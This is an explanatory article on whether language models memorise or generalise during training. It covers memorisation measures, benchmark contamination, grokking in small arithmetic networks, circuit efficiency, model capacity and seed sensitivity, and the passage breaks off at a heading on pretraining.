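# Can large language models be told to memorise or to generalise, and can their training show which they are doing?

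## What do memorising and generalising mean for a language model?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. When a model answers a question correctly, it may have stored the answer during training, or it may have learned a procedure that also works on new questions. *Memorisation* means answering from stored training examples in a way that does not carry over to new cases, while *generalisation* means performing correctly on cases that were not in the training data. The two look alike if the model is tested only on questions from its training data. Researchers care about the difference partly because models can leak stored text, which leads to privacy and copyright disputes, and partly because a high test score means little if the model was trained on the test.

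### How a language model learns

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) defines a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token. To produce text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

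Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Training sets the weights. The training program runs the model on a passage, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. The *loss* measures the model's error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, averaged over tokens. A model that always gives the true next token a probability of 1 has a loss of 0, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. One adjustment of the weights is a step, and one pass through the training data is an epoch.

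Developers keep some data out of training and measure the loss on it. If the loss is low on the training data and high on this held-out data, the model has learned something about the training examples that does not apply to new data. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which let researchers test the model as it was earlier in training.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a language model into six stages, from data preparation to evaluation. In pretraining, the model learns its weights from a huge, varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and the training program makes rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics, the reward can be 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise.

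### Four measures of memorisation

One problem in MATH-500, a public test of 500 maths questions, is to find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. It can be solved with the rule that n must divide 24. Of the eight divisors of 24, all but 1 are greater than 1, so the answer is 7.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, only the opening words of a maths problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word, which is called *verbatim reproduction* and is the most direct of the measures, and then wrote a worked solution ending in 7. Given the same words, Meta's Llama3.1-8B produced a different question about divisors and answered that. When given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 test, a maths-trained version of Qwen2.5 reproduced the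 rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the model, its rate fell to zero. These results suggest that the MATH-500 problems were almost certainly in Qwen's training data. The model might still have been able to work out the 7, because verbatim reproduction doesn't show whether a model can solve the problem it recites.

*Counterfactual memorisation* goes at it through cause and effect: how much worse would the model do on this item if the item had not been in its training data? Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training item x as

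mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x.

For the power problem, one would have to pretrain Qwen again without that problem, ideally several times. Zhang and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using small models of about 112 million weights. They trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. They measured performance as the share of tokens a model predicted correctly. A press announcement written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Stock-market notices made from a template, with only the company and the figures changed, scored under 0.04, because a model that has trained on the other notices gains little from training on one more.

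An easier test is *failure when the problem changes slightly*. If 2³⁶ replaces 2²⁴, the answer becomes 8. A model that still answers 7 is reciting the old answer, whereas one that answers 9 has probably just forgotten to leave out n = 1. The test works only if the change alters the answer. With 2³⁰ the answer is 7 again, so a model that only recites would pass. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers also change the mathematics of a problem, so a failure may mean only that the new version is harder. Removing the question avoids this difficulty. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reports that some models kept a high accuracy on maths problems without their questions and gave the same reasoning as for the originals, which is hard to explain without stored templates.

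The last measure is *low loss on a training item*. A researcher sets a threshold and counts every item whose loss is below it as memorised. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.2 in one experiment, which corresponds to a probability of about 82% per token. Low loss is close to verbatim reproduction but not the same. At 82% per token, a program that samples each token according to its probability has about one chance in 22,000 of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly, while a program that always chooses the most probable token would reproduce it every time. Many studies of training use loss because it is easy to compute at every checkpoint, but it distinguishes storing from understanding less well than the other measures do.

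### Where the measures disagree

Many models can count from 1 to 1,000 without an error. The text has a very low loss and the models reproduce it verbatim, but, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, a model doesn't need a stored copy of the sequence to do this. They collected similar doubtful cases from strings that count as memorised under the usual measures: runs of consecutive dates, hexadecimal codes in order, a repeated slogan, a standard software licence and a well-known passage from the Acts of the Apostles.

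Some of these doubtful cases, such as a run of dates, follow a rule. A model can reproduce others, such as the passage from Acts and proverbs, only because it trained on many copies of them. The counterfactual score is still low for the passage and the proverbs, because removing one copy of a proverb, for example, leaves thousands of others in the training data.

| Measure | A proverb with thousands of copies | A list of consecutive dates |
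|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reproduction | Memorised | Memorised |
| Counterfactual, one copy removed | Not memorised | Not memorised |
| Failure on an altered version | Unclear: an altered proverb has no right continuation | Not memorised, if the model also continues unfamiliar dates |
| Low loss | Memorised | Memorised |

A continuation can be probable because it is tied to its particular opening or because it is common after many openings. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of "The murder was committed by" followed by the placeholder name "John Doe". They compared the probability of each continuation after its own opening with its average probability after openings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier work would label memorised were common after many openings. I would not read that as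 the share the models produced by rule, because a set phrase can be both common and stored, and the test only excludes text that is not tied to one opening.

The measures can even rank the same items in opposite orders. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on strings from an artificial language and tracked one frequent string, one less frequent and one rare. By the low-loss measure, the model memorised the frequent string first, at epoch 6, and the other two at epochs 10 and 12. By the counterfactual measure, it memorised the rare string first and the frequent one last. The frequent string shared most of its patterns with the rest of the data, so a model that never trained on it could still predict it well for a long time. Their own measure, contextual memorisation, is stricter than the counterfactual one. A claim that a model "memorised 10% of its data" is therefore hard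 to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

### Why memorising is not simply a fault

A language model can't work out the birthplace of a minor poet or the boiling point of an obscure compound from a general rule, so it will get such a fact wrong unless it has memorised it. If it memorised the fact from one sentence and then answers a question in quite different words, it has combined a memorised fact with a general command of language. Most useful answers probably combine the two in this way.

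*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a less obvious argument for memorising, which applies even where there is something to generalise about. When a program learns to label photographs, the label "bird" covers many kinds of picture, including common and rare species, close-ups, and distant shapes against the sky. A few kinds are very frequent, and a long tail of others appears only once or twice in the training set. Suppose the set has exactly one photograph of some unusual kind, and nothing in the other photographs would let the program infer its label. Storing the label gains nothing if that kind never recurs, but it will help with future pictures if the kind makes up about one in n of all pictures, where n is the size of the training set. A single example isn't enough to distinguish these cases. In a long-tailed distribution, these rare but recurring kinds together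 make up a good deal of the data, so the best policy is to store the label of every such photograph, including those of kinds that never recur.

Feldman turns this into a bound. For items that appear once in the training set,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of such items that the program gets wrong),

where τ₁ is, in effect, the expected true frequency of an item given that it appeared exactly once. He works through a case with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the ith most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then one of a kind, and each one that the program fails to fit costs at least 0.47/n in accuracy. A program that declines to store them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than it need be, in a setting with ten equally common labels where the best possible error is around 15%.

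The theorem is about labels in classification and assumes that the rest of the data does not reveal the label. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts experiments on images and on language as support, but finds it unclear how far the theory's settings apply to more typical datasets. It also warns that storing wrong patterns can hurt when the data are noisy. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare cases also helps with new combinations of them. In models that generate text, too, learning well seems to involve some memorisation. Ghosh and colleagues found that at the epoch with the lowest loss on unseen strings, the model had already memorised some of its training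 strings under the counterfactual measure, and nearly all of them in the more varied of two artificial languages.

### Why a good fit proves little

Low training loss does not show that a network has found a rule, because a network can also reach it by memorising. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". This left no rule to learn, so a network could fit the training set only by memorising the labels. An image network called Inception still reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, but it scored 9.78% on the test pictures, which is about chance. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% on the training pictures and 85.75%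 on the test pictures.

The two runs had identical training scores, and only their results on unseen pictures distinguished them. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, the network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. In further runs, the researchers randomised only some of the labels, and the networks fitted the noise while still capturing the remaining signal, so one network can memorise and generalise at the same time.

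*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that we cannot explain the success of such networks by assuming they are effectively limited to simple functions, since they can store an arbitrary list and they still generalise on natural data. The experiment does not show that they store natural data the way they store random labels.

### Grokking

In the random-label runs, the network had no rule to find. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that had a rule to find but took a very long time to find it. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, which uses the numbers 0 to 96 and returns to 0 after 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of all possible equations and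 tested it on the other half.

The network got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little learning on the unseen equations until about 100,000 steps, and its loss on them rose for most of that time. Its accuracy on them then climbed, coming close to perfect at around a million steps. This late jump in performance on unseen cases, long after the network has fitted the training cases, is called *grokking*. *Delayed generalisation* is a wider term for any measurable lag between success on seen and unseen cases, whether or not the later rise is sudden.

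The famous curve is a deliberately extreme case. For that run, Power and colleagues left out weight decay, a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero, to show how late the rise can come. With weight decay, the networks needed less than half as many examples to generalise as with most other settings. For one task, when the network trained on 25–30% of all equations, removing 1% of the data lengthened the wait for generalisation by 40–50%. With plentiful data, accuracy on the training equations and accuracy on unseen ones rose more or less together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, accuracy on unseen equations never jumped within the steps allowed, even when the network trained on 95% of the equations. So when accuracy on unseen cases stays flat, the accuracy figures alone can't show whether it will rise later or not at all.

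Researchers have since traced the circuit, the part of the network that carries out the computation, behind one such jump. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. This suggests that grokking depends more on the training conditions than on the subject matter.

### Three senses of "telling" a model

One can tell a model to memorise or to generalise in three quite different ways, and success with one implies little about the others.

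The everyday way to tell a model to memorise or generalise is through an instruction in the prompt, the text that a user gives the model, which leaves its weights unchanged. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested something close to this by giving models changed rules of arithmetic and problems to solve under them. It counted how often the models gave the answer that ordinary arithmetic would give. Even the strongest models tested sometimes fell back on ordinary arithmetic, and the weaker ones often did, even after many worked examples of the new rules.

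A developer can also send a signal during training, through the choice of data, a penalty such as weight decay, or a reward. Ghosh and colleagues reduced memorisation by temporarily dropping strings that a model had already learned. Such signals can have unintended effects. Wu and colleagues trained the maths version of Qwen2.5 with rewards given at random, and its score on MATH-500 rose. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought a reliable gain. They attribute the rise on MATH-500 to the training method, which kept strengthening tokens that were already very probable and so brought out answers that the model had stored in pretraining.

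Finally, a researcher can change the model's internal activity while it runs, which is called steering. In *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual procedure, in which a researcher finds a direction in the activity that is associated with some behaviour, such as dishonesty, and adjusts the activity along that direction to get more or less of the behaviour. They also describe function vectors, which are patterns of activity that make the model perform a particular task when a researcher inserts them, even if the prompt contains no example of the task. Steering requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell frontier models do not normally give users.

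## How does a small network move from memorising to generalising?

In addition modulo 113, 100 + 20 equals 7, because the count returns to 0 after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on such sums until it grokked, and worked out from its weights how it computed the answers. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800 sums. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

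### Addition by rotation

The network's first layer, the embedding, replaces the symbol for each number with a list of 128 numbers. In the finished network these lists followed waves. For a frequency k, the embedding of a number a contained

cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113.

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding one to a moves the point k/113 of a full turn, so after 113 steps it is back where it began, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires.

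Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, but the network holds only the sines and cosines of those angles. Its middle layers combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last layer gives every possible answer c a score, or *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Another identity of the same kind makes this score cos(w(a+b−c)). The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer, because the angle w(a+b−c) is then zero or a whole number of turns.

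In the example 100 + 20 at frequency k = 14, each step of one turns the point by 14/113 of a circle, about 44.6°. The number 100 is at 140.2° and 20 is at 172.0°, not counting whole turns. The identities combine their coordinates into a cosine of 0.67 and a sine of −0.74, the point at 312.2°. The answer 7 is also at 312.2°, so it scores cos 0° = 1. The answer 8 is 44.6° further on and scores 0.71. Eight steps make almost exactly one turn, so the answer 15 is only 3.2° away from 7 and scores 0.998.

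A single frequency therefore barely separates 7 from 15. The trained network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added their scores. If all five count equally, 7 scores 5, 15 scores 1.4, and the next-highest answers after 7, which are 23 and 104, score about 2.6. The frequencies differ between runs, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce different circuits for the same task.

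Nanda and colleagues also intervened in the network to test whether it used the waves in its weights or whether they were a by-product of some other computation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss considerably. The loss fell by 70% when they kept only those five, so the rest of the output had only been adding noise. The last layer reads ten quantities from the layer before it, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. These results suggest that the network used only these frequencies to compute its answers.

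### Gradual change beneath the jump

Because the researchers knew the final circuit, they could check how far it had developed at each earlier point in training. They defined two *progress measures*, quantities that change steadily during training and signal a later jump.

*Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output. It falls as the circuit becomes able to answer on its own. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums after the researchers delete those five frequencies and keep the rest. Memorised answers should be spread across all frequencies, so the deletion does them little harm, but it destroys the rule. If excluded loss rises, the network has come to rely on the rule even for sums it had memorised.

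| Phase | Epochs | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary loss curves stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network was replacing one way of answering with another. The sum of its squared weights fell during the same period, which suggests that weight decay was driving the change. The circuit was already in place by the time the loss on unseen sums dropped. Cleanup removed the memorised answers, which had been adding misleading scores to sums the network had never trained on.

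Researchers can compute these measures only after they know which frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues describe the measures as specific to small networks on one task, and could not use them to predict when the jump would come. The delay disappeared with enough training data, as it had in the experiments by Power and colleagues.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

The phases show memorised answers giving way to a rule, but they leave a puzzle. Training accuracy is already 100% before the change starts, so why does training go on to replace a solution that works? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer that the two solutions cost different amounts. With weight decay, training minimises

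prediction loss + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²,

where α sets the strength of the penalty and the size of the weights is the square root of the sum of their squares. Even when every answer is correct, a higher logit for the right answer still lowers the prediction loss, because the network becomes more confident. Higher logits usually need larger weights, though, and the penalty grows with those. Varma and colleagues describe a circuit as *efficient* if it produces high logits from small weights. A network that contains both a memorising and a generalising circuit can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and letting the other shrink.

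This produces grokking only if the generalising circuit is both more efficient than the memorising one and slower to learn. The researchers checked this logic in a simulation with two built-in tables of answers, each with an adjustable strength. One table was right everywhere, and the other was right on the training data but confidently wrong elsewhere. When the correct table was more efficient but slower to learn, the loss on unseen cases fell late, as in grokking. The loss never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell without a delay when both tables were equally quick to learn. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

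A rule should be more efficient than memorising when the training set is large enough. If one more sum is added to the set, a circuit that computes the rule already gets it right, so its weights can stay as they are. A memorising circuit has to store the new sum, which means larger weights or lower logits. Memorising therefore becomes less efficient as the data grow, while the efficiency of the rule stays the same. With only a handful of sums, memorising is probably more efficient. The two solutions are equally efficient at a size in between, called the *critical dataset size*.

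To test this, Varma and colleagues measured separately how large the weights had to be for memorising and for the rule. Networks trained on random labels could only memorise, and they needed larger weights to reach a given logit as the dataset grew. For the rule, they used networks whose logits came almost entirely from the waves, and the size of the weights these networks needed did not depend on the amount of data. The results varied widely with the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. At the extremes, some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

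The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse. If a network has found the rule and then continues training on a set below the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again. In the experiment, the network's accuracy on unseen sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though it had no errors to correct on the smaller set. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. It set in sharply once the training set was small enough, and the threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay (α). The theory predicts this too, because α affects both circuits alike and the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient.

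Close to the critical size, the two circuits might both contribute to the output, leaving the network with middling accuracy, which the researchers call *semi-grokking*. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, or 12% to 16% of all pairs. At least six ended with middling accuracy, one of them getting 83% of unseen sums right. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. Six networks out of 200 is weak evidence, although the point where the circuits balance is hard to hit because it varies with the random seed. The ungrokking result is stronger evidence, because it follows clearly from the theory and the researchers also found it on other tasks.

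Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their account is that it depends on weight decay. The famous run by Power and colleagues grokked without any. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary training has a built-in tendency with a similar but weaker effect, which would also explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. They don't explain why the generalising circuit develops more slowly. They also expect a sharp jump only if there are no circuits of intermediate speed and efficiency, and a task like language modelling probably has many of those.

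### What rival accounts add

One account of the slow start distinguishes *lazy* from *rich* learning. In the lazy phase, the network fits the training data using the roughly random features it started with, and its weights barely move relative to their size. In the rich phase, it develops new features, such as the waves in the addition network. On this account, the delay is the time before rich learning takes over. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trace the account to Kumar and colleagues, who showed that the delay depends on the scale of the network's outputs, how well the initial features suit the task and the size of the dataset. Lyu and colleagues showed mathematically that certain models with large initial weights and little weight decay go through two similar stages. This fits with *Omnigrok*, which induced grokking outside arithmetic by making the initial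 weights very large.

The lazy-to-rich account and circuit efficiency can both be true. The lazy-to-rich account offers a reason why the network is slow to start learning the rule, which Varma and colleagues take as given. Circuit efficiency explains why the rule eventually replaces memorisation and why removing training data can reverse that change.

Rounding can also keep a network from generalising. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. During training, the score of the right answer can get so far ahead of the others that its computed probability rounds to exactly 1. The loss on that example is then exactly 0, so training on it no longer improves the network. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports that Prieto and colleagues found this kind of failure, which they named softmax collapse, in grokking tasks without weight decay or a similar penalty.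 It stopped the networks from generalising until the researchers changed the function that turns scores into probabilities. So a network that seems stuck at memorising may be held back by rounding, even if it could otherwise learn to generalise.

### How much a model can store

The critical dataset size concerns data that a network can memorise, but the amount a model can memorise is also limited. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings of bits, which, like random labels, a model can only memorise.

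The measure compares the model with a blind guess. If there are V equally likely symbols, naming one of them takes log₂ V bits. If the model gives the true symbol a probability p, it leaves only −log₂ p bits to be specified, and the difference is what it has stored:

stored bits = sum over the training items of (log₂ V + log₂ p).

With 115 possible symbols, for example, encoding one by blind guessing takes 6.85 bits. With a model that gives the true symbol a probability of one half, it takes 1 bit, so the model has stored 5.85 bits about that symbol. When researchers train a model of fixed size on larger and larger random datasets, the total number of bits it stores rises and then levels off at the model's *capacity*.

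Morris and colleagues estimate that GPT-type models trained with 16-bit numbers have a capacity of 3.64 bits per parameter (weight). At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store about 3.6 billion bits, or 455 megabytes, of random data.

Models trained on real text, which has shared patterns to learn as well as individual passages, memorised up to their capacity. On larger datasets, they kept less detail about single passages and learned more of those patterns. *Double descent*, in which the error on unseen data gets worse for a while and then improves again, began at the same point. Morris and colleagues extrapolate that most modern language models train on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average passage was in the training set.

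This resembles grokking, but the comparison is between models trained on different amounts of data, whereas grokking happens within a single run. The pressure to generalise also differs, because a model trained on more data than it can memorise has to generalise, while the addition network dropped its memorised answers even though it had already memorised every training sum.

### A race between two speeds

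If a network must be able to memorise before it can grok, grokking might begin at the size where the network's capacity matches the data. Song and Ye tested this on division modulo a prime number p. (*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks solve multiplication, a closely related task, by turning it into addition, as logarithms do.) They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all possible pairs, usually with ten seeds per size.

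For p = 113 there are 113 × 112 pairs, because division by zero is excluded, and the training set is half of them, or 6,328. Each answer takes log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits to store, since the vocabulary has 113 numbers and two other symbols, so the whole set takes about 43,300 bits. Song and Ye's models could store 0.785 bits per parameter on random data, and at that rate a model needs about 55,000 parameters to hold the training set. That rate is far below 3.64 bits per parameter, but the two studies used different models and training settings, so neither number should be treated as a constant.

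Grokking did not begin at 55,000 parameters. Models well above the matching size still generalised straight away, with no period in which they got only the training pairs right. They had enough capacity to memorise those pairs, but apparently learned the rule first.

Song and Ye therefore measured two times for each model size. The memorisation time is the number of epochs a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on a random dataset with the same information content as the division task. The generalisation time is the number it needs to reach 99% on unseen division problems. The memorisation time depended almost entirely on f, the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

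memorisation time ≈ 12.068 × exp(11.109 f) epochs.

The formula gives about 37 epochs at f = 0.1 and about 3,100 at f = 0.5. For p = 113, these values of f correspond to models with roughly 552,000 and 110,000 parameters, so a model with five times as many parameters memorises the same data about 85 times faster. The formula is a curve fitted to measurements with f between 0.02 and 0.51, and the calculation leaves out runs that did not finish within the allowed 5,000 epochs.

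Larger models also generalise faster, but size speeds up generalisation less than it speeds up memorisation. Small models generalise first, with no delay. As size increases, memorisation becomes the faster of the two, and from about that point models memorise before they generalise. Ranking ten primes between 97 and 139 by the model size at which the two times crossed gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Grokking began in models smaller than the crossing size, typically by about 32%.

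Song and Ye count a model size as grokking if all ten seeds show any delay between 99% accuracy on the training pairs and 98% on the unseen ones. Near the onset, such delays can be tiny. With p = 113, a model of about 138,000 parameters generalised late in every seed, but the shortest delay was only two epochs. This is delayed generalisation in the wide sense, but it is much less pronounced than in the curves from Power and colleagues. The generalisation time and the delay also come from the same record of accuracy on unseen pairs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could locate both the crossing and the onset in only 19 of 42 cases, and the predicted sizes were quite inaccurate.

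### A limit at large primes

Song and Ye also predicted from their measurements that no model of any size should grok consistently beyond p ≈ 168, with an uncertainty range from 149 to 193. Larger primes mean more pairs to memorise, so a model has to be bigger before it memorises quickly, and by then it also generalises quickly. The prediction comes from separately fitted formulas, with different constants from the one above. In these, the memorisation time can't fall below about three epochs, whereas the generalisation time keeps falling as models grow, and beyond the predicted threshold the two curves no longer meet.

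At p = 193, 197 and 199, no model size tested showed a delay in all ten seeds. The boundary is blurred, however. Five combinations of prime and model size above p = 168 did show a delay in all ten seeds, at p = 173, 181 and 191. Some runs showed a delay even at the largest primes, including 30 of the 190 runs at p = 199 and eight of the ten seeds for one model size at p = 197.

Song and Ye timed memorisation and generalisation directly at p = 197, instead of extrapolating from smaller primes, and found that the average times crossed at around 12 million parameters. They also found crossings at five other primes where the formulas allow none, which they count as failures of the extrapolation. Consistent grokking still becomes rarer as the dataset grows, but the formulas don't fully explain why.

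A further test by Song and Ye supports the role of the amount of data. At p = 197, they reduced the training set from half of all pairs to 40%, 30% and 25%. Consistent delays returned each time, starting at about 760,000, 210,000 and 110,000 parameters respectively. Together with the critical dataset size, this suggests that grokking occurs with intermediate amounts of data. Memorising remains the more efficient solution when there is too little data, and the network learns the rule too early to show a delay when there is plenty.

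### Many seeds instead of one

Much of the earlier evidence on grokking comes from a few runs that are hard to compare. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, point out that earlier studies did not separate the effects of architecture, training method and penalties such as weight decay. Ootani studied the effect of chance, using a model small enough to train hundreds of times.

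The model has 11,856 parameters and the same general design as Meta's Llama models. Ootani trained it further on arithmetic with moduli up to 10, written as text, and reported how many seeds succeeded under each condition. A seed succeeded if it reached at least 70% accuracy on unseen problems at some point during training. This doesn't require a long delay between learning the training problems and generalising, and in a typical setting accuracy on the training problems was only briefly higher than on unseen ones. The figures are therefore closer to rates of generalising than of grokking in the strict sense.

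For addition modulo 10, with 80% of all pairs in the training set, 20% of runs succeeded without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01 and 90% with 0.1. At 1.0, every run failed. Nanda and colleagues, and Song and Ye, both used 1.0 successfully with larger networks, so a value that works for one network can fail for another. Verma (*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, 2026) also found that changing weight decay moves networks between memorising, generalising and collapsing.

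The amount of data mattered just as much. On the harder task of computing a·b + c·d modulo 10, the model learned almost perfectly when it trained on 40% of the possible problems, but failed in all ten seeds when it trained on about 8%. That failure could have been mistaken for a limit on the model's ability. In another comparison, Ootani used only 160 training examples. A single model trained on 160 complete problems, 1.6% of the total, and never succeeded. A pair of models, one trained on 80 multiplications and the other on 80 additions, each covered 80% of its own smaller task. Together they solved the full problems in all ten seeds at the better weight decay. Part of that success was memorisation, since in many runs the addition model was much less accurate on pairs it had not trained on.

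Ootani then changed computing details that should not affect the outcome. A processor can split a calculation among several threads, which changes the order in which it adds numbers and therefore how the last digits are rounded. Using four threads instead of one, with the same seed, data and starting weights, reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 cases. Accuracy on unseen problems fell from 80% to zero in one run and rose from 25% to 100% in another. The total number of successes rose only from 74 to 81, a difference well within chance. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor reversed 19 of 100 outcomes, but the total number of successes was almost the same, at 86 and 85.

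Before these paired comparisons, Ootani's early results seemed to show that changing the number of threads cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, that using a graphics processor cut it from 95% to 45%, and that the network could not learn the harder arithmetic task. Ootani attributes all three results to the choice of seeds. The paired runs support this for the threads and the graphics processor. But the training conditions seem to explain the third result better than chance does, because the task failed with all ten seeds and became learnable with more data.

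The tiny model also lacked part of the addition network's circuit. Its embeddings did not arrange the digits on a circle, even in runs that generalised. Its outputs were more regular when it generalised, but Ootani notes that this is partly true by definition, since the task's correct answers follow a repeating pattern. A network can evidently learn modular addition without the circular embedding that Nanda and colleagues found.

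Ootani recommends reporting success rates across many seeds and treating a dramatic result from one run as a hypothesis to test. It is still unknown whether rounding can decide the outcome in large models, because averaging over many more weights may cancel such small differences.

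## Does sudden generalisation occur while large language models are pretrained?

Some abilities appear abruptly during pretraining, and small language models can succeed on familiar phrases before they succeed on unfamiliar ones. The evidence that large models grok is far weaker, partly because the original definition of grokking assumes an experimental setup that pretraining doesn't provide.

### Why the original definition does not carry over

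The original experiments trained networks repeatedly on some equations from a single table and tested them on others from the same table. In single-pass pretraining, a model trains on most passages about once, so it cannot fit a fixed set of examples and then keep training on them. There is also no matched test set. Developers measure loss on web text but accuracy on exam-style questions. The model also learns spelling, geography, arithmetic and programming all at once, and the timing may differ for each.

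A large model also has far too little capacity to memorise all its training text first, the way the addition network did. At the 3.64 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25.5 billion bits, or 3.2 gigabytes. OLMoE, an open model of that size from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on about 5 trillion tokens. A loss of 2.7 on ordinary text means that each token contains, on average, 3.9 bits of information that the model can't predict. If OLMoE used its whole capacity to store those bits, it could hold about 6.5 billion tokens word for word, or 0.13% of its training text. This estimate is rough, because Morris and colleagues measured models of a different design. A model can still memorise particular passages, especially ones that appear many times in its training text.

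Plentiful data should also make delayed generalisation rarer, as it did in Song and Ye's arithmetic experiments, although web text is very different from arithmetic.

### Many jumps in one smooth curve

The loss of a large model usually falls smoothly during pretraining, but this doesn't rule out sudden gains in individual skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed the quantisation hypothesis, under which a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces that it either has or lacks, and it learns the most frequently useful pieces first.

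Suppose there are ten skills, each needed for its own share of the tokens, with the kth skill's share proportional to 1/k. The most common skill then covers 34% of tokens and the rarest 3.4%. Suppose also that learning a skill immediately cuts the loss on its tokens from 3 to 1. The overall loss starts at 3.00, falls in visible steps to 2.32, 1.98, 1.75 and 1.58 as the model learns the four most common skills, and reaches 1.00 after the tenth. With 10,000 skills, the hundredth lowers the overall loss by only 0.002 and the thousandth by 0.0002, which is too little to see among the ordinary fluctuations of training. The loss on the tokens that need the thousandth skill still drops suddenly from 3 to 1.

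Michaud and colleagues compared language models of increasing size and found that the loss fell abruptly on some tokens and gradually on others. A smooth average loss is therefore compatible with sudden drops on individual tokens, but isn't evidence for them. A sudden drop is grokking only if the model was already answering the skill's training cases from memory.

### Claimed local grokking in OLMoE

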